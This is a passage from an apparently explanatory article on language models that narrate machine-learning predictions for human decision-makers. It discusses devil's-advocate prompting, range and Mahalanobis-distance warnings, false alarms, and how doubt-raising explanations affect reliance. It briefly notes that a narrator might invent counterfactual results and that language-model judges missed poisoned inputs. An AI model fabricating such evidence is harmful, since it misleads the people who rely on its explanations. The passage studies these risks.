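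Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory, and one example shows why. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and one document denied that a professor had said this. The explanation presented the denial as evidence against the claim and the words inside the denial as evidence for it. This may describe what influenced the model, but it does little to help a reader decide whether the claim is true.

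### Devil's advocates

In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh and colleagues propose that the narrator take a more active role by challenging the prediction and its explanation. They suggest seven prompting strategies, which include having it point out when two attribution methods disagree, describe a small change that would reverse the decision, look for different treatment of different groups, and ask readers to examine their own assumptions.

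Several of these strategies need information that a SHAP table doesn't contain. In one sample text, the predictor is 78% confident but its decision boundary is unstable. In another, reducing a feature by 10% would reverse the decision. Someone would have to run the predictor on altered inputs to find this out. A narrator given only the usual table and an instruction to be critical might invent the result, which would be no better than inventing a justification.

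Other strategies need no extra calculation. A narrator could remind the reader that SHAP values are often computed as if features were independent, or ask whether something outside the data could explain the case. These points are safe but general, so a reader who sees them beside every prediction may soon stop reading them.

Suh and colleagues say their strategies still need testing. The closest experiment they cite, by Chiang and colleagues, used a language model as a devil's advocate in group decisions about an AI's recommendations. The groups found it useful, but that doesn't establish that it improved their decisions.

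### Warnings from outside the narrator

A separate program could check the inputs and warn the reader before the narrative begins. The simplest check is whether each value lies within the range of the predictor's training data. This check would probably have caught every poisoned week in the electricity experiment, whereas the language-model judges that read the narratives missed most of them.

Some inputs are unusual only in combination. A long loan is normal and so is a small one, but a long loan for a small amount may be a typing error. For two features, a standard measure of how unusual a combination is, called the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

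$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the features differ from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose loan term and loan amount have a correlation of 0.8. A loan that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a D² of 2.5. A loan whose term is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose amount is 1.5 below has a D² of 22.5. When the two features follow a joint normal distribution, only 1% of cases have a D² above 9.2, so the program would flag the second loan and not the first.

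The warning could be a fixed sentence, such as "This loan is unusually long for its amount, so check the entry before using the estimate." Keeping it separate from the narrative prevents the narrator from explaining the oddity away. Showing it first is a precaution, since little firm evidence exists on how presentation order affects reliance. The narrator could also receive the same information, because language models have sometimes rejected a wrong result when given the necessary details.

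For narratives, this too is still a proposal, and it would not catch every problem. The false 38-year-olds in the census experiments had an ordinary age, so a range check would pass them. It would also miss most ordinary mistakes, such as refusing an applicant who would have repaid. It would give no warning about a predictor trained on the wrong repayment records, because the new applicants would look just like the old ones.

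False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error, and a program flags nine of them along with 5% of the other 990. Staff would see about 59 warnings, only nine of them real. If they learned to ignore the warnings, the program would no longer protect anyone.

### The costs of doubt

Correcting the text is cheap. Zytek and colleagues paid about 0.38 US cents to generate and grade each narrative. In He and Martens's loop, writing a draft, revising it twice and evaluating each version takes six requests to a language model, or 18 if five evaluators vote. The main drawback is a short delay, which can be hidden from the reader.

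Remedies that make people think also take up their time. Participants in the fact-checking experiment needed about 30 minutes for eight claims and a questionnaire, which would be slow for an officer with dozens of applications a day. People also like these remedies less. In the exam experiment, they rated 72% of the two-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% of the one-sided ones. Participants who saw a dissenting model reported less trust in the AI's predictions, but the AI was wrong on eight of 20 reviews, so little trust was warranted.

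The most serious drawback is that people also reject right predictions. In the exam experiment, people with two-sided explanations accepted right answers about 7 percentage points less often than people with one-sided explanations, and wrong answers about 11 points less often. In the fact-checking experiment, people who read reasons for the uncertainty used right verdicts about 5 points less often than people who read reasons for the verdict, and wrong verdicts about 7 points less often. Both trade-offs were worthwhile in these experiments because half the answers were wrong.

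If these differences are real and held for more accurate predictors, each remedy would lower the share of correct decisions once the predictor was right more than about 61% of the time. For a credit model that is right 75% of the time, either remedy would be worth using only if accepting a wrong prediction did at least about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.
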